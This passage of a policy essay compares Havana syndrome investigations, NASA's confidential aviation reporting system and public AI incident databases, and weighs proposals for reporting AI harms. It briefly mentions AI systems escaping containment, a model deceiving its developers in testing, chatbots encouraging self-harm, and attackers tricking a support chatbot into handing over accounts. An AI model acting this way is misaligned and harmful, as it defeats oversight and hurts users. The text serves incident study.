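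Some work continued. Scientific American's *Pentagon Reportedly Testing Radio Wave Device Linked to ‘Havana Syndrome’* described reports that the Pentagon was testing a device that emits pulsed radio waves and contains some Russian parts. The government had spent more than $10 million on the device in the last days of the Biden administration. A positive test would show that such a device can hurt people, but investigators would still need evidence that someone had pointed one at an American. In July, Biddle (2026) reported in *Company That Bragged It Could Track U.S. Spies* that a phone-tracking firm had joined a government task force on the syndrome.

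That month the Pentagon also renamed its own team on the subject from "Anomalous Health Incidents" to "Directed Energy Bio-Effects". The new name includes the disputed cause, so an analyst there may find it awkward to report that a patient had a migraine. Air Force officers taking UFO statements in 1966 also worked under a presumption about the cause, because a regulation told them that most sightings were of familiar objects.

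Butler (2026), in *Havana Syndrome hits the homefront*, wrote in October that doctors at Walter Reed, the military hospital near Washington, were treating at least six new cases, but hospital treatment doesn't establish what made these patients ill. The public evidence still doesn't link any government to a particular case, and scientists haven't agreed on an explanation for the panel's core cases.

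### How a mixed group can hide a real one

Suppose 100 people report symptoms, and 10 of them have an inner-ear injury from the same outside cause. The other 90 have ordinary complaints that don't affect balance. On a balance test, healthy people average 100 points with a standard deviation of 15, and the injury lowers a person's score by 20 points on average. Researchers compare the 100 patients' scores with those of 100 healthy people.

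The table shows the results for everyone who reported, for a group that meets strict criteria, and for the injured alone. Eight of the 10 injured people and eight of the other 90 meet the strict criteria. The last column gives the standard error, roughly the size of difference that chance alone tends to produce.

| Patients compared | Number | Injured | Average score | Shortfall | Standard error |
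|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who reported | 100 | 10 | 98 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Those meeting strict criteria | 16 | 8 | 90 | 10 | 4.8 |
| The injured alone | 10 | 10 | 80 | 20 | 5.0 |

With everyone included, the shortfall is smaller than its standard error, so the researchers would report no significant difference. That would be correct about the average patient, even though 10 people would have a serious injury. Under the strict criteria, the shortfall is about twice its standard error, and chance alone would produce one that large in fewer than one comparison in 20.

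If a share *p* of the patients have an injury that lowers the score by *d*, the average falls by *pd*. The number of patients needed to detect that fall is roughly proportional to 1/(*pd*)². Researchers therefore need about 100 times as many patients if a tenth of them are injured as they would if all of them were.

NIH's studies had fewer patients than this example, so comparing averages across all the patients could have missed a small injured group. The National Intelligence Council acknowledged the same problem in 2025. It said its analysis could be wrong if important symptoms were "hidden amid more common symptoms". Officials said they had explained the vast majority of cases, but that doesn't rule out a small injured group either, because explaining 90 of 100 cases reveals little about the other 10.

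None of this is evidence that an injured group exists. A researcher who compares enough subgroups will eventually find one that differs by chance, so researchers have to choose the criteria for each subgroup before anyone sees the results.

Strict criteria also exclude some injured people, two of the 10 in the example. That is acceptable in a study but not in a clinic. If an agency used one definition for both, it would have to either dilute its research or turn away patients. The expert panel recognized this danger and wrote that "no case should be discounted" and that its focus on the core cases did not make the others less important.

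### The case for ordinary causes

The skeptics can be right even if everyone honestly reported real symptoms. The agencies agreed in both assessments that people had done so, and asked only what had caused the symptoms.

Investigators had also searched extensively, examining hundreds of reported incidents in the United States and abroad. In some key cases they had comprehensive information about the location and still found no sign of hostile activity. A campaign against Americans in many countries over several years would have needed operators, equipment and orders, each of which could have left a trace. One agency replied in 2023 that American intelligence had missed some adversaries' activities before. That is true, but it becomes a weaker answer the more places investigators search without finding anything.

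The early medical evidence had also weakened. The first doctors to study the Havana patients thought they had a new syndrome or something like a traumatic brain injury, and this shaped the whole investigation. Other researchers then found flaws in that work. In 2021 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, reviewed preliminary NIH data and saw no consistent set of injuries. By then many officials had heard that they might be targets of a weapon that causes brain damage. People who hear that will pay more attention to a sudden headache and are likely to find it more frightening.

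The expert panel's results are weaker evidence against this view than they first seem. The panel chose the cases that were hardest to explain and made the lack of a known cause part of the definition, which partly accounts for its finding that known conditions could not easily explain them. The other three characteristics are better evidence, because the panel found no earlier description of the full combination in the medical literature.

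The conduct of William Burns, the CIA director under President Biden, also counts against Crawford's charge that officials wanted a convenient answer. Burns began the job expecting to find that Russia was responsible, according to Lillis, and ordered a broad investigation. He gradually changed his view as analysts kept failing to find a link.

On the public evidence, ordinary causes probably explain most of the reports. But there is too little reliable information to say what caused the core cases, and GEIPAN would probably have put many of them in its category C.

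### Disbelief, pressure and secrecy

Marc Polymeropoulos, a senior CIA officer, woke in a Moscow hotel room in December 2017 with severe vertigo and nausea. In WUNC's *New cases of 'Havana Syndrome' grow as cause remains a mystery* (2021), he described his search for a diagnosis as an "incredible journey" through multiple doctors. Crawford found that injured intelligence officers had to arrange and pay for complex care themselves, and that many who spoke to the subcommittee feared retaliation. In June 2026, he alleged in the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairman Crawford Statement on Director Gabbard’s Recall* (2026) that the government had used the assessment to discredit patients and impede their care. Both assessments described the reports as sincere, but a patient whose employer blames an existing condition or an ordinary illness may still think the employer doesn't believe them.

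Some patients also came under pressure to take part in research, and NIH stopped its work later in 2024 because of concerns that people outside NIH had coerced participants. Bhattacharya called the findings "deeply troubling" and a possible breach of the rules that protect research subjects. Coercion can affect who joins a study and how frankly they answer questions, though it doesn't alter a brain scan. It also gave patients a good reason to reject results that some of them already distrusted.

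Secrecy made the dispute harder to settle. The IC Experts Panel wrote that researchers had credibly shown disruption of "these biological systems" in cells and tissues, but censors blacked out the preceding passage, which presumably named the systems. Doctors treating patients would have wanted that information. The censors also removed the panel's entire recommendation on detectors. The full report came out in March 2023, still heavily redacted, according to Microwave News' *Pulsed RF* (2023).

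Many patients believe that secret intelligence proves Russia's guilt, while most of the agencies maintained that secret intelligence was evidence against any foreign role. Neither the patients nor the public could compare the two claims. The agencies had also given false explanations in the past to protect secret aircraft, so their assurances alone were unlikely to persuade many people.

### Care before agreement on the cause

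In 2021, while the cause was still disputed, Congress passed the HAVANA Act, which allows agencies to compensate employees and their dependents for qualifying brain injuries. Applicants don't have to prove that a foreign government was responsible, although the law's full name, the Helping American Victims Afflicted by Neurological Attacks Act, implies that they were attacked.

Compensation was slow to arrive. The Pentagon began reviewing applications in 2025 and announced its first payments, nearly $3 million in total, in July 2026. The Pentagon did not disclose how many people had received them, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon disburses Havana Syndrome compensation, rebrands team focused on ‘Directed Energy Bio-Effects’* (2026). The law also left one medical dispute unresolved. Applicants have to show a brain injury, which is difficult if scans look normal and the available blood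 tests were developed for a different kind of injury.

Early care can also produce better evidence. The expert panel reported that many people treated immediately after an event had improved, though some might have recovered anyway. Samples from a few patients showed brief early rises in markers of nerve cell damage, so the panel wanted doctors to test people within hours. If patients have to prove an attack before seeing a doctor, those markers will probably have faded by the time they arrive.

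An office that receives AI reports could follow the same rule when someone says that a chatbot worsened a relative's mental illness. On the day the report arrives, it could direct the family to medical help and ask the company to preserve the conversation logs. It could then take months to judge what the chatbot contributed. It should record the help separately from the judgment, so that nobody later treats a payment as proof of the claim or a doubtful finding as a reason to refuse care.

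## NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation

Intelligence officers with Havana syndrome had to report their symptoms to the employer that would judge them. American pilots were in a similar position in 1975, when the FAA, which could suspend their licenses, asked them to report safety problems, including their own mistakes. A year later NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began receiving the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since collected more than 2.3 million reports, and people who want a similar system for AI often use it as a starting point.

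### Why the FAA handed over its program

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), United told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

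The FAA set up a reporting program the following spring. In *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), the agency admitted that many incidents probably went unreported because people feared enforcement. It had also learned from an earlier program on near-collisions that people's willingness to report depended largely on anonymity. It therefore promised not to discipline anyone involved in a violation if one of them reported it within five days, except in cases of reckless operation, gross negligence, willful misconduct, crime or an accident.

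But the reports still went to the FAA. Its form asked for a name and signature, and the agency promised anonymity only on request and only as far as the law allowed. On August 15, 1975, less than four months after the program began, the FAA signed an agreement for NASA to take over. According to the FAA circular now in force, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency made the change because reporters would be anonymous and more information would come in if NASA received and analyzed the raw reports. The FAA continued to pay for the program.

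The waiver itself did not become more generous overall.

| | FAA program, 1975 | NASA system, current terms |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | FAA | NASA |
| Reporter's identity | Protected on request, as far as the law allows | Removed, except in reports of accidents or crimes |
| Deadline for the waiver | 5 days | 10 days |
| Who avoids a penalty | Everyone involved | Only the person who reported |
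| Earlier violations | No limit stated | None found in the previous 5 years |

Pilots now have longer to file, but one pilot's report no longer protects the rest of the crew. The biggest improvement for a nervous pilot is that the regulator doesn't learn who wrote the report. The FAA's *NASA Reporting* also credits an advisory committee of aviation groups, whose members helped develop the program from the start.

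NASA began operating the system in April 1976. Billings, who helped design it, recorded 1,464 reports in the first quarter. NASA sent 130 alerts about possible hazards in that time. It got responses to 108, and someone was acting on 70 of those.

### From filing to publication

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, once flew through a corner of the controlled airspace around a busy California airport. Another radio call had drowned out part of a controller's instruction to "remain clear," and Accascina took it as permission to enter. Nothing serious happened, but a misunderstood clearance had also led to the TWA crash. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* (August 2026), Accascina describes reporting the mistake to NASA because it was a credible place to tell the truth.

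Most reports now reach NASA through airlines. In its 2025 *Supporting Statement*, a request to keep collecting the reports, NASA expected about 126,000 aviation reports a year. It expected airlines to forward 107,100 of them, about 85%, from their own safety systems. NASA's independence still protects those reporters from the FAA, but it may do little to hide them from their employers, who receive the reports first.

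Specialists then screen each report, usually within five working days. Hooey (2021) wrote in *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* that they have at least ten years' experience in jobs such as flying, air traffic control or maintenance. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, which covers the period to the end of 2023, two analysts read every report, but Koteskey mentioned only one in *ASRS Reporting*, an October 2024 talk to private pilots. The analysts look for urgent hazards, combine reports of the same event and decide which reports to study in full. They may phone the reporter to clear up anything confusing.

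They have to do that early. The top of each form is a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, which NASA stamps with the date and sends back, keeping no copy. NASA also removes other identifying details from the account and destroys the original. This prevents anyone from leaking the reporter's name later, but it also rules out further questions to that witness. Removing dates and times also makes later investigation harder, as with pilots' UAP reports.

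If a report describes a hazard, NASA warns someone before finishing its full analysis. One pilot reported that a patch of concrete beside a runway at Los Angeles International Airport looked like a taxiway, and that an aircraft could leave the runway there by mistake. In January 2023 NASA sent the airport manager a notice containing no details that could identify the pilot. The airport replied that the patch was part of a tunnel structure and could not be removed. It was already green with a yellow X, and it met the official standards. The airport still agreed to enlarge the X and move it closer to the runway.

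NASA can't order anyone to make such a change, so a confidential warning can reach the right office without the problem being fixed. NASA sent 2,212 alerts between 2006 and 2015 and received 939 responses, or 42%, according to NASA (2016). In NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), an issue of the system's monthly bulletin, a controller described a small aircraft crossing the path of a jet on its approach to Teterboro, New Jersey. The controller was "absolutely begging" someone to review the approach and wrote that colleagues had complained about it for years.

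The last step is to publish anonymized reports in a database that anyone can search. NASA also publishes a bulletin, *CALLBACK*, which typically gets more than 1.5 million reads a year. A pilot at a small flying club can therefore learn from an airline captain's mistake, which the TWA crew could not do in 1974.

### The limited immunity

The FAA promises not to use a report, or any information derived from it, in an enforcement action, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. It may still learn of the same violation from another source, such as a controller, and record a finding against the pilot. Even then, it will not impose a civil penalty or suspend the pilot's certificate if all of these conditions hold:

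- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident, or an action under section 44709 of the federal aviation law that reveals a lack of qualification or competence;
- no earlier FAA enforcement action found that the person had committed a violation in the five years before the event;
- the person proves that they delivered or mailed a written report to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

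The strip that NASA returns proves that the pilot filed a report, and the pilot needs to show it only if the FAA opens a case. The FAA can still record a violation when it waives the penalty, so a pilot who benefits from the waiver once may not qualify again for five years.

NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, with the names still attached. A separate program covers many air traffic controllers.

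The FAA wrote in 2021 that nobody had breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management, and Koteskey made the same claim in 2024. Both agencies have an interest in saying so. But a pilot who lost a license because of a leaked report would have good reason to complain publicly, so it would be hard to hide many breaches for almost 50 years.

### What the reports cannot show

NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023 and 11,992 in June 2026 alone. Processing them costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report at the volume expected in 2025. At that price NASA can't study every report closely. Linda Connell, then the system's director, told InvestigateWest, "We could do more if we had more." Fewer than 20% of reports enter the database, according to FAA's *Business Rules*, and the Flight Safety Foundation put the share at 13% for 2008 to 2011.

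Analysts choose which reports to study in full, so the database is not a random sample. NASA warns users of its *ASRS Database Online* that it doesn't verify the accounts. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's measurement. It adds that some people may report mainly to reduce their own blame, though it thinks this is becoming less common. For these reasons, and because many events go unreported, the FAA advises against using the reports to measure trends or compare how common different problems are.

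Reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) fell by 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, because the pandemic had grounded much of the fleet. When reports recovered in 2023, NASA called the increase a sign of a "healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. That may be partly true, but the comparison was with 2020, and the 2023 total was slightly below the 2019 total. A new agreement with a large airline to forward its reports could also raise the total without any change in safety or in pilots' attitudes.

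Accidents seem to affect how many people report. Kolomiiets (2026), in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus*, summarizes a study by Gao and colleagues of accidents and voluntary reports in US commercial aviation over time. They found that accidents "Granger-cause" reports, which means that adding past accidents to past reports improves predictions of how many reports come later. This doesn't prove that accidents cause people to report, but a crash may plausibly remind crews why near misses matter. If so, an analyst who saw reports rise after a crash might wrongly conclude that flying was still getting more dangerous.

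Kioulepoglou and colleagues, whose work Kolomiiets also summarizes, interviewed pilots operating in Greece, who said they didn't report incidents because they feared blame and stigma and worried about their careers. Interviews can't measure how many reports each of these reasons prevents. The American waiver deals with punishment by the regulator but can't stop colleagues from thinking less of a pilot who admits a mistake, which confidentiality does more to prevent.

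Billings thought the value of incident reports came from careful study of the narratives, not from counting events. The Los Angeles taxiway is a good example, because a single report was enough. NASA concedes that the accidents the system prevented are unknowable, so nobody can calculate how many lives it has saved.

### Proposals for AI

Aviation doesn't rely on voluntary reports alone. Airlines must report accidents, and an independent board investigates them. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, recommended a similar mixture for AI. They wrote for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, and proposed three channels to an independent outside body:

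- mandatory reporting, in which regulations require organizations to report certain incidents;
- voluntary reporting, in which individuals and groups may report others under clear guidelines;
- citizen reporting, in which members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups report what they find.

Dixon and Frase argued that each channel is inadequate without the others. Healthcare had relied on voluntary reporting, which missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. A mandatory channel can get reports from a company that would prefer to stay silent, but only about incidents that the law defines. An engineer could use the voluntary channel to report a near miss outside that definition, and a family could report harm the company didn't know about. They also wanted common categories for all reports and an independent agency to investigate the most serious incidents.

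In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) also supported a reporting system for AI harms. They pointed out that existing regulators could act on many of the reports without new powers over AI.

In August 2026 the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, published a different kind of proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). A working group of the Open Secure AI Alliance drafted it within a week of the alliance forming. Participating organizations would share findings, mainly about AI security incidents, and might eventually publish some of them. Governments and standards bodies could join only as "non-controlling observers".

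Accascina supports the idea but objects that no public body plays NASA's role for AI. Companies that build or use AI would therefore decide what counts as an incident and how much to publish, and a company might cite safety to keep an embarrassing failure secret. Accascina wants individual reports to stay confidential and their lessons to be public by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions that someone outside the company can review.

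The best reply is that industry can act sooner than governments can agree, and Accascina accepts this. But adding public oversight later can take a long time. Accascina compares SAFE with the management of internet addresses, which the US government began moving to private leadership in 1998. In Accascina's view, that system took until 2016 to gain the international legitimacy it needed. Under Accascina's modest remedy, international organizations would help design categories and distribute lessons, but would have no veto and no access to confidential reports. This would broaden participation, but a nervous reporter would still have no neutral recipient like NASA.

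Justin Philip Flores raised two harder objections in a comment on Accascina's article. Pilots report partly because they get limited immunity for it, and Flores doubted that lawmakers or voters would offer the same to AI companies, especially after several had disclosed that their systems had escaped containment. He also pointed out that controllers and radar operators can see an aircraft without anyone's report, whereas an AI oversight body would depend on what companies chose to tell it. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least offer a common system of record where none exists. That would be a reasonable start, but it doesn't explain why a company would report something damaging.

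The two objections are connected, because immunity is worth little to someone who is unlikely to be caught. If a regulator has a probability *q* of discovering a violation without a report, and the penalty would cost the offender *L*, waiving the penalty is worth *qL* on average. For a pilot whose suspension would cost $20,000, the waiver is worth $6,000 if the chance of discovery is 30%, but only $200 if it is 1%, which may not be enough to make reporting worthwhile. A company that alone holds the logs of a failure may well face odds closer to 1%. Immunity would therefore do little to encourage it to report unless audits, mandatory reports or outside witnesses made discovery more likely, which is an argument for CSET's mixture of channels.

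The contrast between aircraft and AI is only partial. Radar shows where an aircraft went but not why its crew thought they had permission to go there. NASA's reports are valuable largely because they supply the reason. Outsiders can also notice some AI failures. In one of Flores's own examples, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected an intrusion involving OpenAI five days before OpenAI disclosed it.

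A closer copy of the aviation system would also not give companies immunity. NASA notes that its reports come from individuals and not businesses, so the equivalent for AI would protect the engineer who made or noticed a mistake. An engineer usually has no license to lose and is more likely to fear being fired. NASA's smaller reporting system for railroads is a possible model. It operates under agreements between the railroad regulator and individual rail companies, and its reporters can be protected from action by their employer as well as from fines. AI companies could sign similar agreements.

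Anonymity would be harder to provide in AI than in aviation. Thousands of crews fly the same types of aircraft, yet NASA removed even the make and model from its database until 1995. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, and a description of one model's unusual behavior could let its developer work out which team the report came from.

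## Public databases of AI incidents

No public body plays NASA's role for AI, so researchers studying what goes wrong with AI systems rely mainly on databases of events that are already public. Four of these are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC Repository, MIT's AI Incident Tracker, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. They find events and define incidents differently, so a harm that appears in one may be missing from another.

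### How events get in

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database (AIID), recalls starting work on it in 2018 because companies kept repeating mistakes that nobody had recorded. Members of the public submit published material, mostly news articles but also court filings, academic papers and social media posts, and human editors review it. By mid-2026 AIID had received 5,866 submissions and listed 1,460 incidents, according to Mengesha and colleagues, up from just over 750 incidents in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Only 123 named contributors made 84% of the submissions, and most of them sent in articles they had happened to read, so AIID's coverage depends heavily on what a small group reads.

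Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Editors ask five questions about each submission:

- Did a specific event happen?
- Was there an identifiable AI system?
- Did the system help cause the event?
- Did it harm someone or something, or nearly do so?
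- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

To judge cause, they consider whether the same harm would probably have happened without the AI system. A legal citation that a chatbot invented does not count while it is in a lawyer's private draft, but it does once the lawyer files it in court.

Editors attach later articles and lawsuits about an event to its existing record. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator investigates, the investigation goes into the record of the obstruction. A separate event with the same system, similar causes and similar harm is a "variant". Hazards that have not yet led to an event are "issues". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) described a backlog of issues that had built up because they did not fit the definition of an incident.

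AIM relies on software instead of volunteers. It draws on 150,000 news sources and more than a million stories a day, according to the OECD. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the software retrieves AI-related events from Event Registry, a news service. A language model then reads a summary of each event and labels it an incident, a hazard or unrelated. By mid-2026 AIM listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The software groups articles about the same event within a rolling four-day window, so it may count an article that appears a week later as a separate incident.

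Independent researchers created the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository. It also accepts submissions from the public. Mengesha and colleagues did not include it in their mid-2026 counts.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to label each incident in AIID by its possible causes and the harm it did. It distinguishes ten types of harm and rates severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The tracker adds no incidents of its own, but its labels fill a gap. AIID hosts several sets of categories, and Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody has applied any of them to the full database. The model still makes mistakes, according to the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, but it writes a short justification for each label, which helps people investigate errors. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports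 that the model agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, though this is reassuring only if experts usually agree.

### Competing definitions

If a warehouse robot starts moving dangerously near a worker and a colleague cuts the power, AIID's editors would record a near harm, which they count as an incident. AIM would list the event as a hazard, because the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, such as an injury, a violation of rights or damage to property. AIAAIC could count it as an incident, because its definition covers sudden public events that cause or could cause harm.

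If the robot had detected the problem and shut itself down, AIID's editors would usually leave the event out, because a built-in safeguard had worked as designed. This rule excludes many trivial errors, but also some events that an engineer would want to know about, since a safeguard that has to act every week may eventually fail. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI.

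The word "alleged" in AIID's definition is just as important, because it lets editors record a claim without endorsing it. Suppose a family claims that a chatbot encouraged their son to harm himself, the company denies it, and a court will not rule for two years. The editors can record the event at once, with "allegedly" in the title. If the company settles without admitting fault, they continue to treat the claim as an allegation. If later reporting undermines the claim that an AI system was involved, they revise or remove the record.

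The drawback is that AIID's total includes claims that may be false. AIID admits an incident with only one adequate source, so a court's finding and an untested complaint each add one to the count. GEIPAN scores the evidence for every case, but AIID's editors show how strong the evidence is mainly through their wording, which a count of the records doesn't reflect.

AIM's language model is given only a summary of the news, so it can't check whether the harm happened, even though AIM's definition sounds stricter. AIM can find only the harms that journalists cover. Reporters usually check their facts, which offers some protection against invented claims. But if no newspaper covers the family's story, AIM will miss it, though the family could still send AIID a court filing.

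Heavy coverage can also make a few cases look like many. Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, an American user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

| | AIID | AIM |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries, 2024 | 2 | 8 |
| Matching entries, 2025 | 12 | 77 |
| Separate individual cases, 2024 | 2 | 1 |
| Separate individual cases, 2025 | 6 | 3 |

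In 2025, AIM had more than six times as many entries on suicides linked to chatbots as AIID, but they covered half as many separate cases. The rest of AIM's entries were duplicates or articles about the general problem. The search of AIM used filters that may have missed some cases. The ratio also may not apply to other topics, because coverage of these suicides is unusually heavy.

AIID's entries also varied in how many users each one covered. The researchers' software estimated that the 12 entries from 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. The number is high because a few entries summarized evidence about large numbers of users. One of those drew on an OpenAI statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking. Sidhu and colleagues say it is still unsettled whether one model harming many people, or the same failure recurring, counts as one incident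 or thousands.

### Six places where an event can drop out

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a public database as a funnel with six stages:

1. Detection: the harm happens and someone could detect it.
2. Attribution: someone recognizes that an AI system failed.
3. Recording: someone makes a record of the harm, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
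5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the event fits the database's definition.

If *p*₁ is the share of events that pass the first stage, *p*₂ the share of those that pass the second, and so on, the share that reaches the database is

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅ × *p*₆.

Suppose 1,000 robotaxi collisions and 1,000 unfair loan refusals happen in the same year. Suppose also that, at each stage, 90% of the collisions pass but only 60% of the loan refusals do.

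| Events left after | Collisions | Loan refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 900 | 600 |
| Attribution | 810 | 360 |
| Recording | 729 | 216 |
| Disclosure | 656 | 130 |
| Capture | 590 | 78 |
| Scope | 531 | 47 |

Losing a tenth at each stage removes nearly half of the collisions. Almost all of the loan refusals are lost, even though most pass each stage. Someone who compared the totals would think that collisions happened about 11 times as often as loan refusals, when the two were equally common.

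Even if a database's editors made no mistakes, they would list only 130 of the 1,000 loan refusals, because they control only capture and scope. For the other 870, either the applicant never learned that an algorithm had treated them unfairly or no record of the refusal reached anyone willing to report it.

A fatal crash that a regulator investigates, or a shocking chatbot reply that spreads on social media, is likely to reach a public database. Mengesha and colleagues expect this to be less likely for bias cases that end up in court and for terrorism-related incidents that governments keep quiet for security reasons. The harms most likely to be missed are slow and spread over many people, especially poor people or those far from English-language media. Their example is a credit-scoring model that penalizes residents of certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language.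 No single applicant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem.

Some events that are very important to AI safety researchers would also be left out. If a model tried to deceive its developers during an internal test, the company might tell nobody. If the company published the result, AIID's editors would probably file it as an issue rather than an incident, because their rules generally exclude errors that occur only in testing.

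### One form for many recipients

People who find a flaw in an AI system often don't know where to report it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems, including those of AI developers, incident databases and cybersecurity bodies, and drew on consultations with 49 experts from 32 organizations. Only three allow anonymous reports: Anthropic's, AIID's and that of the CERT Coordination Center, a cybersecurity group at Carnegie Mellon University. The forms range from 7 fields for OpenAI's security reports to 53 for MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI systems.

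The experts who report flaws wanted short forms, while the companies that receive the reports wanted details such as the model's version and whether the person had reached the model through a website or another company's product. When a flaw affects several companies' models, the person who found it has to fill in a different form for each company. The researchers found little evidence that developers pass such reports on to competitors.

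FLARE-AI is a free, open-source form that accepts reports of any kind of flaw, whether or not it has caused harm. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the report involves child sexual abuse material, whether harm has already happened, and whether someone with bad intentions could use the flaw. If the report involves child sexual abuse material, the form stops and directs the person to the right authorities, because possessing or sending the evidence may itself be illegal. Otherwise, the form uses the answers to sort the report into one or more of four types: real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard.

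The form then shows only the questions relevant to that type. Reporters must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. They can then download the report without FLARE-AI storing it, or send it to several developers, security agencies and databases at once.

Early sorting would help with disclosure and capture, where events are lost because people don't know whom to tell or give up after the first form. It also requires less of the reporter than most systems do, because a person can usually say whether someone was hurt without knowing what "vulnerability" means to a security engineer.

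But accepting a wide range of reports and making them easy to copy both create work for the staff who screen them. If 1,000 reports each go to five organizations, staff have to screen 5,000 copies. Software can also now write plausible reports in bulk, and security researchers warned that slightly different versions of the same report could flood the system.

FLARE-AI has an optional field where the reporter can identify the chat session so that the developer can find its logs. Those logs may also identify the user's account, so a reporter who fills in the field may lose anonymity. Pilots would face the same choice between giving useful detail and staying anonymous if they added dates and times to their UAP reports. Longpre and colleagues tested early versions of FLARE-AI with security researchers, who reported real flaws they had found. The team has not yet measured whether it leads more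 people to report.

### Matching new reports to known incidents

AIID's editors have to decide whether each new article describes an event they have already recorded. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tested software that could help. It turns the title and text of a report into a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents its meaning, and does the same for every known incident. It then compares the report's vector **a** with each incident's vector **b** by calculating

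similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|),

which is close to 1 when the two texts have similar meanings. The editor sees a list of incidents with the most similar at the top.

The researchers used 815 incidents and 3,805 reports from an October 2024 copy of AIID, and kept 475 of the reports for testing. The best model put the correct incident in its top three 98.2% of the time. It scored 77.2% with titles alone, and an older method that mostly counts shared words scored 58.4% with the full text. In another experiment, the researchers added training reports in the order they had appeared. The score dipped to 88.3% partway through and was 95.3% with all of them.

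Software with these scores would save editors a lot of searching. But every report in the test belonged to an incident already in the database, so the test did not measure whether the software could recognize a new one. The software always ranks some incident first, even when none in the database matches the report.

Suppose AIID lists an incident in which attackers tricked a company's support chatbot into handing over customers' accounts. A new report describes the same chatbot handing over accounts with no attacker involved. The company, product and harm are the same, so the software would probably rank the old incident as the closest match. An editor who accepted that suggestion would add the report to the old record. The incident count would not rise, and engineers reading the record would keep looking for attackers even though the new failure had a different cause.

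AARO's satellite software is less likely to make this mistake because it tests for a specific cause, whereas two texts can be very similar even if the events had different causes. AIID's rules offer some protection. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to guess when they are unsure whether two events are the same, and warn them not to trust the software's suggestions without reading the source. But this requires editors to spend time reading, and the software is supposed to save them that time.

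Researchers could measure the risk by hiding an old AIID incident from the software, giving it the first report about that incident, and checking whether it returns no match. To return no match, the software would need a minimum similarity score. A high minimum would split one event into several incidents, as AIM's four-day window sometimes does, while a low one would file new failures under old incidents.

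### What the databases can support

A well-documented entry can show that a type of harm has happened at least once. That is often enough for an engineer deciding what to test, just as one report was enough to get the markings beside a Los Angeles runway changed. Mengesha and colleagues also treat the counts as a reasonable minimum for most harms, because so many events go unrecorded. The counts are less reliable as a minimum for heavily covered topics until someone removes duplicates and checks the allegations.

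The counts cannot show which company's products are safest, and Atherton and McGregor warn against using them as safety rates without data on how much people use each system. They add that a lack of records does not mean a country or industry has had no incidents. Pringle wrongly drew that kind of conclusion about meteorites from a lack of records.

Trends have similar problems. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. But the shares add up to 100%, so the share about privacy could fall just because newspapers wrote more about deepfakes.

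Without usage data, a rise in incidents can make chatbots look more dangerous even when each conversation has become less likely to contain a bad response. In both databases, the number of separate self-harm cases tripled between 2024 and 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that Americans' conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm also tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million. Conversations in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share of the total fell from 60% to about 33%.

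The estimates are rough because they rest largely on figures from OpenAI and assume that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT. OpenAI measured responses in especially challenging conversations, so the true share of bad responses was probably lower in both years. Still, counting news stories could not have separated the growth in use from the change in safety.

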